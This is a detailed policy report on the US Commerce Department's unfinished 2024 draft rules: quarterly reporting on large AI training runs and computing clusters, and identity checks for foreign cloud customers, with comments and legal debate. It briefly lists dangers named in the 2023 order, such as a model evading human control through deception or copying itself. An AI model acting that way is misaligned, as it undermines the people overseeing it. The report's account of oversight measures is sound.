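# Slow US Commerce Department rulemaking on AI model reporting and cloud customer checks

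## What did the Commerce Department set out to regulate, and with which powers?

In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys defense-related industry, published two draft rules on artificial intelligence. The draft of 29 January would have required cloud companies to verify who their foreign customers were and report any who rented US machines to train a large AI model. The draft of 11 September would have required developers of the most advanced models and owners of the biggest groups of AI computers to report to BIS every quarter. On 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump rescinded the 2023 AI order that had led to both drafts. BIS had not finished either rule by then.

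To train an AI model, developers use computers to process a large body of data and adjust the model's numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs improve. In the Federal Register (2024), BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, so later fine-tuning counts as well as the first long run. The size of a run is measured in operations, which are single calculations such as one addition or one multiplication. The largest runs need a computing cluster, which is many machines on a fast network working on one job. Developers without a cluster can rent one through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies processing, storage or networking and the customer chooses what software to run on it.

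### Section 4.2 of the 2023 AI order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2, he gave the Secretary of Commerce instructions on reporting.

Under paragraph (a), the Secretary had 90 days to *require* reports. Companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showing an intent to develop one, were to tell the government on an ongoing basis about their current and planned training, who owned and held the weights, and the physical and cyber security protecting the training and the weights. They were also to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster was to report its existence, location and total computing power.

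Biden had given the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce agency, 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming, so the first reports were due six months before the guidance. In the meantime, companies were to report any tests they had already run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

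The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards against misuse.

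A company cannot easily say in advance whether a model it has not yet trained will have such abilities, and paragraph (a) covered planned training too. Paragraph (b) therefore dealt in computing power. The Secretary, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, was to define technical conditions for the models and clusters subject to reporting, and to update them regularly. Biden set no deadline for this, but he did set interim thresholds:

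- for models in general, more than 10^26 operations in training, which is a hundred trillion trillion;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of organisms, more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure;
- for clusters, machines in a single data center, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

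The links may be indirect, so if machine A connects to B and B to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster. A cluster exactly at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or a little under twelve days. Real clusters run below their maximum and take longer.

Paragraph (c) gave the Secretary 90 days to *propose* regulations requiring US cloud providers to report each foreign person who dealt with them to train a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The report had to give at least the person's identity and the existence of the training run. Many foreign customers buy US cloud services through a foreign reseller, who holds an account with the US provider and resells the service. US providers would have to cut off any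 reseller that did not report such training runs to them, and would pass the reports to Commerce. The interim test was narrower than in paragraph (b). A model had to exceed 10^26 operations and be trained on a cluster above the hardware threshold, and there was no lower threshold for biological models.

In paragraph (d), Biden gave the Secretary 180 days to propose regulations covering the resellers' customers. US providers would have to make sure that foreign resellers verified the identity of every foreign person who opened an account and kept records of their names, addresses, means of payment, email and phone contacts, and the internet addresses they logged in from. The Secretary could exempt particular resellers or types of account, for instance if they followed good security practice.

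No paragraph of section 4.2 obliged a developer to obtain permission before training or releasing a model.

### The 2021 cloud order

The plan to check cloud customers predates the concern with AI training. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, the White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). The order addresses foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, then switch servers and destroy the evidence before investigators can get information through legal process. It does not mention AI. O'Brien (2021), then national security advisor, said the order closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole".

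Trump gave Commerce 180 days to propose regulations for notice and comment on two matters. One was a requirement that US providers verify the identity of any foreign person who obtained an account, and keep much the same records that Biden later wanted from resellers. A US provider is any US person offering IaaS, including the foreign branches of US companies, and IaaS includes free trials as well as paid services.

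Commerce could also use two "special measures" to ban accounts or attach conditions to them. The measures could apply to customers in a foreign country where significant numbers of people supplied or used US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or to a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before acting, the Secretary had to weigh the harm to US providers' competitiveness and the effect on legitimate business. No special measure could take effect until 180 days after the identity rule became final, so this stronger power depended on a rule that BIS never finished.

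The calendar dates below are counted from the signing of each order.

| Instruction | What Commerce had to do | Deadline | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 cloud order, section 1: identity checks | propose a rule | 18 July 2021 | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
| 2021 cloud order, section 2: special measures | propose a rule | 18 July 2021 | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
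| 2023 AI order, 4.2(a): developer and cluster reports | require the reports | 28 January 2024 | Defense Production Act |
| 2023 AI order, 4.2(b): technical conditions | define and update them | none | Defense Production Act |
| 2023 AI order, 4.2(c): foreign training runs | propose a rule | 28 January 2024 | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
| 2023 AI order, 4.2(d): resellers' identity checks | propose a rule | 27 April 2024 | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |

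Neither president set a date for a final rule. Commerce could comply with every cloud requirement by publishing a draft, and it did so with a single document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). That draft came out on 29 January 2024, one day after the deadline in paragraph (c), three months before the one in paragraph (d), and two and a half years after Trump's deadline. Only paragraph (a) required companies to be reporting by a given day.

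### The two statutes

A president normally needs authority from Congress to impose duties on private companies. For paragraph (a), Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, and modeled on the War Powers Acts of the Second World War (Neenan and Nicastro 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). The government is better known for using the act to have manufacturers fill its orders first, but the relevant part here is section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*.

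Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including by requiring reports, making companies keep records, inspecting books and premises, and taking sworn testimony. Since 2003 the section has expressly covered studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. Presidents have delegated this power to Commerce, which has delegated it to BIS. BIS uses it mostly for "industrial base assessments", which survey a sector's capacity and weak points. In the reporting proposal, it argued that arms makers, builders of signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity firms already use AI, so the government cannot judge the defense industry without knowing the state of advanced models.

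Congress requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they demand information, and to make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. Anyone who willfully refuses a lawful demand risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Information that a company submits in confidence stays confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully leaks it risks the same penalties.

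The Act is also temporary. When Biden signed his order, most of it was due to lapse on 30 September 2025. Congress has since moved the date to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026), and a draft spending bill would extend it further (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The president was still using the Act after the original date (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). The power in section 705 lasts for two years after any expiry.

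The cloud instructions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Under the act, a president who declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad may block or regulate dealings in which foreign persons have an interest. President Obama declared the relevant emergency, over malicious cyber activity from abroad, on 1 April 2015. The 2021 and 2023 orders both count as further steps under that emergency, and a White House (2025) notice still listed them as such in March, two months after Trump had rescinded Biden's 2023 order. Biden reported the new record-keeping duties to Congress in the White House's *House Document 118-75*.

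This explains the odd wording of paragraph (c). The emergency concerns cyberattacks, so the reports had to cover models that could be used in cyberattacks, even though the interim test was based only on size. It also explains why the government needed two rules. The emergency powers apply to transactions that involve a foreign interest, and give the government no obvious way to question an American company about a model it trains at home on its own machines.

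### From draft to binding rule

An executive order is an instruction to officials. Biden's order bound the Secretary of Commerce, but developers and cloud companies had no new duties until the Secretary used one of the statutes. The Secretary would usually do this by issuing a regulation, and most of the steps toward a regulation create no legal duties for anyone.

An agency that is unsure how to write a rule can first publish a set of questions, called an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. Commerce issued one for the 2021 cloud order on 24 September 2021 and received 21 comments. After any such notice, an agency publishes the full draft text as a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Some companies begin to prepare at this stage, but they can ignore the proposal without penalty.

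The public then comments on the proposal. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make rules, sets no minimum comment period. Regulations under the Defense Production Act are exempt from that statute and instead follow the Defense Production Act's section 709, *Public participation in rulemaking* in the U.S. Code, which requires the agency to take comments for at least 30 days and answer them in writing when it publishes the final regulation. BIS took comments for exactly 30 days on the reporting proposal and for three months on the cloud proposal.

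Under Executive Order 12866 of 1993, the White House reviews any rule classed as "significant", as the reporting proposal was. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a unit of the president's budget office, reviews the text before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it publishes the final rule. The office circulates the text to other departments and can return it to the agency for changes. Companies must comply with the final rule from the effective date printed in it.

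An interim final rule is faster because the agency issues a binding text at once and takes comments afterwards. Section 709 of the Defense Production Act allows this if urgent and compelling circumstances make prior comment impracticable. The rule must be temporary, the agency must publish its reasons with it, and the public must have at least 30 days to comment before any permanent version. The Interior Department issued one under the same Act in December 2026, on priority orders for energy, which was to bind companies from the day of publication, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). This route suited the cloud rule poorly, since Trump had asked for a proposal open to comment and Biden, too, had asked only for proposals.

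BIS could question developers even sooner, because the words "or otherwise" in section 705 allow it to demand information without writing a new rule. Nobody has to answer a federal questionnaire that lacks a valid control number from the budget office, but BIS already had one for its industry surveys. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in paragraph (a), it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It proposed the reporting rule seven and a half months later.

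## What would AI developers and owners of computing clusters have had to report?

The reporting proposal would have added one section, 702.7, to BIS's industry survey regulations in title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A company planning a very large training run or computing cluster would have had to notify BIS by email every quarter, but would not have needed its approval. BIS would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them.

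### Who had to report, and about what

Under the text BIS published in the Federal Register, the reporting duty would fall on every "covered U.S. person", meaning any US citizen or permanent resident, any other individual in the United States, and any organization set up under US law, including its foreign branches. BIS defined a company broadly enough to include universities and nonprofit research centers. A foreign company's American subsidiary would be covered because it is organized under US law. A foreign developer with no people or legal entity in the United States would not be covered, even if it trained its model on rented American machines. BIS meant its cloud proposal to cover that case.

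A covered person had to give notice of two kinds of activity, whether already under way or planned for the next six months:

- conducting any AI training run that uses more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster with network links of more than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

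The training trigger applies to "any AI model", so a developer would not have had to decide whether its model was dangerous before sending the email. The term "dual-use foundation model" reappears only in the list of topics BIS would ask about. BIS left out models trained mainly on biological sequences and planned a separate survey for them.

BIS also specified how to count operations. A chip training a model mostly multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and BIS would have counted that step as two operations, as the industry does. Chipmakers advertise higher speeds for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS excluded those figures with the words "without sparsity".

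Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI in 2023 and 2024, has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the reporting threshold. The chip can do about twice as many operations on less precise 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would be enough on that count. BIS did not state which count to use. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is roughly two and a half times as fast, so a cluster would need about 40,000 chips, or 20,000 on the 8-bit count. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI, estimates that the largest known AI data center, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, or seven times the threshold on the 16-bit count.

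A cluster exactly at the threshold would take just under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations at its full theoretical speed, and about 35 days at a third of that speed, which is closer to real use. The New Carlisle site would take about five days if its chips worked as one cluster at a third of their peak speed. All of these times are much shorter than the three months between reports.

The cluster test is narrower than the interim one in Biden's order in one way and broader in another. BIS raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted clusters with 200-gigabit links, the usual speed for the generation of chips before the H100. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center, so several buildings joined by fast enough links could count as one cluster. BIS explained neither change. It wrote in the introduction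 to the draft that it had included the order's technical conditions and was also seeking comments on updated ones, but the regulation itself contains only the updated ones.

### One training run through the calendar

Notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each listing the activities planned for the following six months. A developer that planned a training run well in advance would therefore have reported it to BIS twice before it began.

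After each notice, BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days from receiving them to answer. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them, and another 14 days each time they were still incomplete. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days to respond and could ask for more time.

Suppose the rule had been in force from the start of 2025, and a developer planned a training run from 1 August to 31 October that year. In the table, the dates on which BIS writes to the company are invented, but the company's deadlines follow from the draft rule.

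| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | The notice looks ahead to 15 July, so the run is still too distant to report. |
| 15 April | The notice looks ahead to 15 October. The developer reports the run. |
| 1 May | BIS sends its questions. |
| 31 May | The answers are due. |
| 10 June | BIS returns the answers as incomplete. The developer has until 24 June. |
| 1 July | BIS asks for a clarification. The developer has until 8 July. |
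| 15 July | The developer reports the run again, and BIS may ask about anything new. |
| 1 August | Training begins. |
| 15 October | The developer reports the run as under way. |
| 15 January 2026 | The developer reports the run one last time, as finished. |
| 15 April 2026 to 15 October 2027 | The developer sends seven quarterly emails affirming that it has nothing to report, and may then stop. |

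BIS would have known of this run three and a half months before it started. It would have learned much less about a run that a company decided on just after a notice. If the company decided on 20 April and finished training by 10 July, the whole run would fall between two notices.

The draft doesn't make clear whether the company had to report such a run at all. In the introduction, BIS wrote that quarterly reports would cover the past quarter as well as the next six months, but the paragraph of the regulation on what to put in the notice mentions only planned activities. The law firm Skadden, in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024), interpreted the reports as covering both past and planned activities. If companies had only had to report planned activities, the last two rows of the table would each begin a quarter earlier.

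BIS also made an error in the introduction, where it wrote that covered persons with no activities to report "would only be required to affirm that fact" each quarter. Read literally, this would require every American, including children, to email the Commerce Department four times a year. Under the regulation itself, only people who had already reported something would have to send affirmations.

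### What BIS would have asked

The draft lists four topics that BIS's questions "must address". Three come from Biden's order: training, the weights, and red-team results. The fourth was BIS's own addition, although BIS listed it among the order's requirements. It covers other information on the safety and reliability of dual-use foundation models, and any "activities or risks" that raise national security concerns. BIS could also ask about other topics, since the draft says its questions "may not be limited to" these four.

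The list leaves out two things that Biden had asked for. One is computing clusters, which none of the four topics covers, although acquiring a cluster was enough to trigger the duty to report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, pointed this out in its comments and proposed a fifth topic on the location, capabilities, use and security of clusters.

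The other omission concerns tests for the order's four dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. BIS named all four in the introduction, but the regulation refers only to "relevant AI red-team testing". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, recommended putting the list into the binding text in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). METR also noted that the draft asks companies how they have tried "to improve performance on these red-team tests", which could mean the opposite of what BIS intended. If a test measures how well a model helps someone build a biological weapon, better performance means the model is more dangerous. METR suggested replacing "performance" with "safety".

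Companies that had answered the January 2024 survey would not have had to repeat themselves, only to report changes since.

### BIS's estimates and its reasons

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The range is wide given that BIS had questioned the main developers that January, though it may have kept the range vague to protect their answers. BIS estimated that the work would take all new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. It expected the number of companies to grow, but said updates to the thresholds might limit the growth.

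BIS gave four reasons in the Federal Register for using the Defense Production Act. Arms makers and other defense suppliers will need advanced models to keep up with foreign competitors, so the government must know how many American companies can build them and whether to stimulate more development. Models used in weapons and other equipment must be reliable, because an accident could kill people, so the government must know how developers test them. Models must also withstand attack, so the government must know how developers secure them. Foreign adversaries or terrorists may use such models to develop weapons, so the government must know which dangerous abilities developers have found to decide whether to invest in defenses.

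In *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), lawyers writing on the blog Inside Government Contracts accepted the stated defense purpose. They expected the government to use the answers to find models secure enough for defense work and gaps that it might pay companies to fill. Skadden's lawyers thought BIS could also use what it learned to inform future export controls on the models themselves.

### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

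BIS also wrote that the threshold for models "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*. On that page, Epoch expected the largest models to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations during 2024 if the computing used in training kept growing fourfold a year.

That forecast was a few weeks early. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3 as the first model over the threshold. Elon Musk's xAI released it in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order behind the draft. In a list from mid-2025, Epoch AI put Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though it called the Opus figure speculative and thought the true figure could be as low as half the threshold. The largest training run Epoch knew of in 2026 was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26.

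In May 2025, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would be above the threshold by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It expected more than 200 by the start of 2030. An exact public count is difficult because many developers do not publish how much computing they use. Epoch often has to infer the amount from a model's benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models whose true figures it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Reports under section 702.7 would have given BIS the true figures for American developers, including for unannounced models.

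BIS took comments until 11 October 2024 in docket BIS-2024-0047, and several commenters doubted that the number of operations was worth counting. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) called computing power "a poor measure of AI model risk". The center, a think tank that favors light regulation of data and AI, argued that some huge models are harmless, while a smaller, better-designed one could be dangerous. It wanted thresholds based on performance, and noted that the AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, had already advised developers to judge risk by a model's capabilities.

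MIRI agreed with much of this but still supported the threshold. By its account, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations in September 2024 would take about an eighth as many two years later, well below the threshold. Developers can also improve a finished model cheaply by fine-tuning it, giving it tools, or letting it compute for longer before it answers, as OpenAI had just done with its o1 model. MIRI concluded that training computation was imperfect but appeared to be the best measure available. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) likewise supports the threshold as "interim and evolving".

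A performance test is also less practical here, because the draft asked for notice of planned runs and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A developer does know roughly how much computing it is about to pay for, which is enough for a threshold used only to decide whom to question. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise treats computing thresholds as an initial metric for picking out models that need closer evaluation. A harmless model above the threshold would create some paperwork for its developer, but missing a dangerous model below it is the more serious error. BIS could have reduced that error only by lowering the threshold or adding a second test.

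It is less clear whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. MIRI thought BIS might have to lower it, because better methods make smaller training runs more capable. BIS hinted at raising it to keep the number of companies manageable, and Epoch warned that regulators would have to raise such a threshold or cope with a large number of models. If the government wants to watch only the few most advanced developers, the threshold should rise as they advance. But if it wants to know about every model that could help someone make a weapon, the threshold should fall as such models come to need less computing power to train. BIS gave both purposes and did not choose between them.

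The Center for Data Innovation also worried that when volunteers in several countries build an open-source model together, it can be hard to say who owns or possesses the weights. BIS did not answer this directly, but it wrote in its analysis of small businesses that passing the thresholds takes "vast computing power". Loose groups of volunteers do not have that, so the problem would mostly not arise for them. The question would matter more for a large company that publishes its weights, since thousands of strangers would then possess them.

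### Open-ended questions and sensitive answers

Developers were more worried about what BIS might ask than about having to report at all. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) summarizes the filings from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it only to make sure that safe and reliable AI remained available. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), a trade group, wanted BIS to draw up a standard questionnaire in an open consultation and to consult again before changing it.

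Safety groups saw the same open wording as an opportunity, and their filings suggest how long the questionnaire might have become. METR suggested asking for scores on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and for studies comparing how well people plan a biological attack with and without a model's help. It also proposed asking how much a company's own staff expected AI progress to speed up in the coming year. MIRI's list included forecasts of future abilities, details of employees who had recently left, and how each cluster could be shut down in an emergency, citing a fire at a French data center where it took three hours to turn off the electricity. MIRI also wanted data on customers who bought large amounts of computing below the threshold, in case they were splitting up their work to avoid reporting.

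The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) argued that such breadth would defeat the purpose, because BIS would receive more than it could evaluate. It also criticized questions in the January 2024 survey. SIIA wanted companies to have room to explain the safeguards they often put into the finished product as well as the model. It thought BIS paid too much attention to whether a company would "pause" development and too little to whether the right safeguards were in place. It also wanted the questions to reflect the role of outside evaluators, who advise companies but seldom decide whether a model is fit for release.

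Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, defended the flexibility. Regulators do not yet know which facts about advanced models will matter, and he thinks they can find out only by asking and gaining experience. That is a good reason for leaving the list open, but it does not explain why BIS could not publish each new set of questions for comment, as CCIA had asked. A yearly consultation would have reduced BIS's flexibility only slightly.

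Commenters who disagreed on most other points agreed that email was a poor way to send the reports. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on collecting and storing it. SIIA described the practice of emailing an encrypted attachment and then emailing the password separately, which gives no protection if an attacker can read the inbox. It recommended keeping the data in an isolated system and suggested using the portal where software suppliers already file security statements with the government as a model. METR recommended end-to-end encryption, with a public key that companies could use, and defenses against phishing. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform.

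The draft required email only for the notices and affirmations. BIS would have decided later how companies had to submit the detailed answers, so it could have fixed most of the problem without changing the rule. But a notice alone would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign spy, since it reveals that a company will start a giant training run within six months.

BIS had already promised to treat the answers as confidential under section 705, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and CCIA also wanted the reports exempted in writing from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether the reports would be exempt.

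Secrecy could also get in the way of other agencies that might need to act on what BIS learned. MIRI proposed three levels of protection. The strictest would cover companies' training methods, the middle level would let BIS pass test results to the AI Safety Institute, and the lowest would cover general information that could do little harm if leaked. IAPS, a research institute for AI policy, went further in *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, suggesting that BIS might become a clearing house that sorted the reports and sent them to whoever needed them. IAPS also wanted a voluntary channel through which companies' staff could report concerns. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, made a similar request for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. None of the proposals resolves the conflict between sharing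 information and keeping it secret, since every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

### How much work every quarter?

Industry's most common complaint was about how often companies would have to report. The Chamber wanted reports once a year. CCIA and SIIA wanted them once or twice a year, and CCIA also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer BIS's questions. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to answer.

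All three trade groups divided BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours by 15 companies, got 333 hours a year per company, and said the true figure would be higher. The Chamber's reason was that a single report would need lawyers as well as people from the teams that run the machines, train and test the models, and forecast customers' demand. This is plausible, but none of the three groups gave its own figure. The Chamber also called 333 hours the maximum per company. Under BIS's estimate it is the minimum, because 15 was the upper limit on the number of companies. With only five companies, the same total comes to 1,000 hours each.

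Even 1,000 hours is about half a year's work for one person. The Center for AI Policy called the reporting costs minimal compared with those of developing large models or running clusters. In financial terms it is surely right, since Epoch puts the capital cost of the New Carlisle data center alone at $35 billion. The companies' better argument is that the few experts who can answer such questions are the ones they can least spare.

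The trade groups had a stronger argument about repeated reporting. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber all asked whether the owner of a cluster had to report it again every quarter for as long as it ran. The regulation covers "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which are one-time events. But BIS wrote in the introduction that a company must keep reporting for as long as it "continues to meet the reporting requirements", and a company whose cluster is still running arguably does. CCIA proposed that an owner with no changes to report should simply confirm that the cluster was still operating. BIS had already written in the introduction that companies with no changes could send "a simple notification", but it had not put this in the rule.

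MIRI, by contrast, thought quarterly notices were about right and reports less often than every six months would be insufficient. It also wanted a company to tell BIS promptly, for example within one business week, if it unexpectedly decided on a run above the threshold. IAPS also asked for reports between the quarterly dates. The case for such reports is stronger now than it was in 2024. At the speed worked out above, the largest known data center could complete a run of 10^26 operations in under a week, and a company could start one the day after sending its notice.

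### Can a defense law support safety reports?

The most consequential objection was that BIS had no power to issue the rule. Republicans in Congress had raised it before BIS published the draft. At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte of California told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the Defense Production Act was meant for securing munitions in wartime, and that the companies that would have to report "have nothing to do with our defense supply chain", according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). Raimondo replied that defense today is more than "tanks and missiles", and that AI, chips, data centers and drones are all part of it. A few days later Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to her that Congress had "never expressly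 enacted" such requirements, in a letter mainly about how the department was hiring its AI staff.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, made the same case in its comments and asked BIS to withdraw the draft. It called the Defense Production Act an emergency power, argued that AI was not an emergency, and objected that the reporting would go on indefinitely. In its earlier account of the hearing, the group also argued that the law exists to cure shortages of critical goods and that the country had no shortage of AI.

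Bullock replies that section 705 is broad, since it lets the president collect any information "necessary or appropriate" to administering the act, including industry studies. Congress has widened the act's definition of national defense over the years to include homeland security, energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents of both parties have used the act for non-military purposes, for example to supply California with natural gas during its energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Bullock also answers the objection that there is no shortage, arguing that the government has to collect information to find out whether there is one.

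Bullock conceded that the proposal was new in one respect, because section 702.7 had no end date. BIS had used section 705 mainly for single surveys that ended in a report, including one on the AI industry in 1994. He found nothing in the act that barred a continuing survey. He also noted that President George H. W. Bush, on signing a renewal of the act in 1992, had objected to using section 705 in peacetime to collect such data from American companies. Bullock thought critics could fairly object on policy grounds, but that a legal objection would be much harder to sustain.

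He has the stronger argument on the wording of the statute, at least for most of what BIS wanted to know. Whether a model is reliable enough for a missile launcher, and whether a foreign government could steal its weights, are ordinary questions about the defense industry. Tests of whether a chatbot can copy itself are less closely connected to that industry. BIS justified asking about them by saying that the government might need to invest in defenses, but that reasoning could justify an industrial survey about almost any risk to the public. Some supporters seem to have recognized this weakness. The Center for AI Policy advised BIS to mention critical infrastructure in its reasons, since the act covers it, and urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly.

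In October 2024, Bullock thought a court challenge to the rule was unlikely. A lawsuit would probably have had to come from a developer subject to the rule, and none of the leading developers that commented objected to mandatory reporting as such. They had already voluntarily promised to give the government similar information. Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the draft soon unless the next administration scrapped it. BIS never adopted one, so no judge has had to decide whether section 705 authorizes such a rule.

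## What would cloud providers have had to check and report?

The cloud proposal would have required American companies to tell BIS about foreign AI developers that rented their machines, a group that BIS's reporting proposal left out. Only one of the draft's eleven sections covers AI training. Most of the others concern ordinary hacking and would have affected every foreign customer of an American cloud company, including someone trying out a small server for free.

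The draft rule would have applied to any US person who offers IaaS, including American firms that resell a larger provider's computing, but not to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. BIS considered exempting small firms but decided against it, because an attacker could use a small provider to harm the wider network. A company that broke the rule would have faced penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The civil fine is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations carry a maximum of a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison, compared with $10,000 and one year for refusing to answer a survey under the Defense Production Act.

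### Finding out who the customer is

Each provider would have had to write and follow a customer identification program. For every applicant, it would first have had to find out whether the customer and all of its beneficial owners were US persons. BIS defined a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises substantial control over a customer, or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. If everyone is American, the rest of the rule does not apply to the account. If anyone is foreign, the provider must collect at least:

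- a full legal name, or every name under which a business operates;
- an address and the places from which the customer will use the service, plus, for a company, the country whose law governs it and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address and a phone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer logs in, with the date and time of each login.

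If three friends in Lyon owned 50, 30 and 20 percent of a company that wanted to rent an American server, the provider would have to identify the company and the first two friends. It would have to identify the third only if he exercised substantial control, a term that BIS left open and asked the public to comment on. The same checks would apply to a Delaware company if a Canadian living in Toronto owned a quarter of it.

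The provider could check these details against documents, by other means, or both, as long as it reached a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. BIS let each provider adapt its methods to its size, products and risks. It did not ask for national identity numbers, which it considered burdensome and unnecessary.

BIS was less clear about what information Americans would have to provide. In the introduction, it wrote that providers would collect the minimum data from all existing and prospective customers and then verify only the foreign ones. The regulation itself requires the minimum data only for foreign customers and owners. But it also requires providers to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be American, so in practice they would have had to ask every customer for some information.

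The draft was also inconsistent on timing. It required providers to verify a customer before opening an account, but also to set out in their programs how a customer could use an account while the checks continued. BIS asked for comments on whether to allow such early access. A program had to state when the provider would refuse an applicant, restrict an account or close it, and how a legitimate customer who failed the checks could get help.

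Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after a customer closed an account or last used it. Investigators could have requested the records through the usual legal channels, but BIS would not have received them routinely. Each provider would have sent BIS a yearly certification describing its methods and giving its number of customers, a list of its foreign resellers and details of every foreign account it had been unable to verify. BIS could also have demanded a copy of any provider's program within ten days, ordered the provider to fix it and requested an audit.

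### Resellers and exemptions

Many foreign customers buy through resellers abroad, which BIS cannot easily regulate, so the draft placed the duties on the resellers' US suppliers. A US provider could deal only with foreign resellers that ran identification programs of the same standard. If the provider received evidence that a reseller had no working program, or made no good-faith effort to keep hackers out, it had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it had to end the relationship within 30 days.

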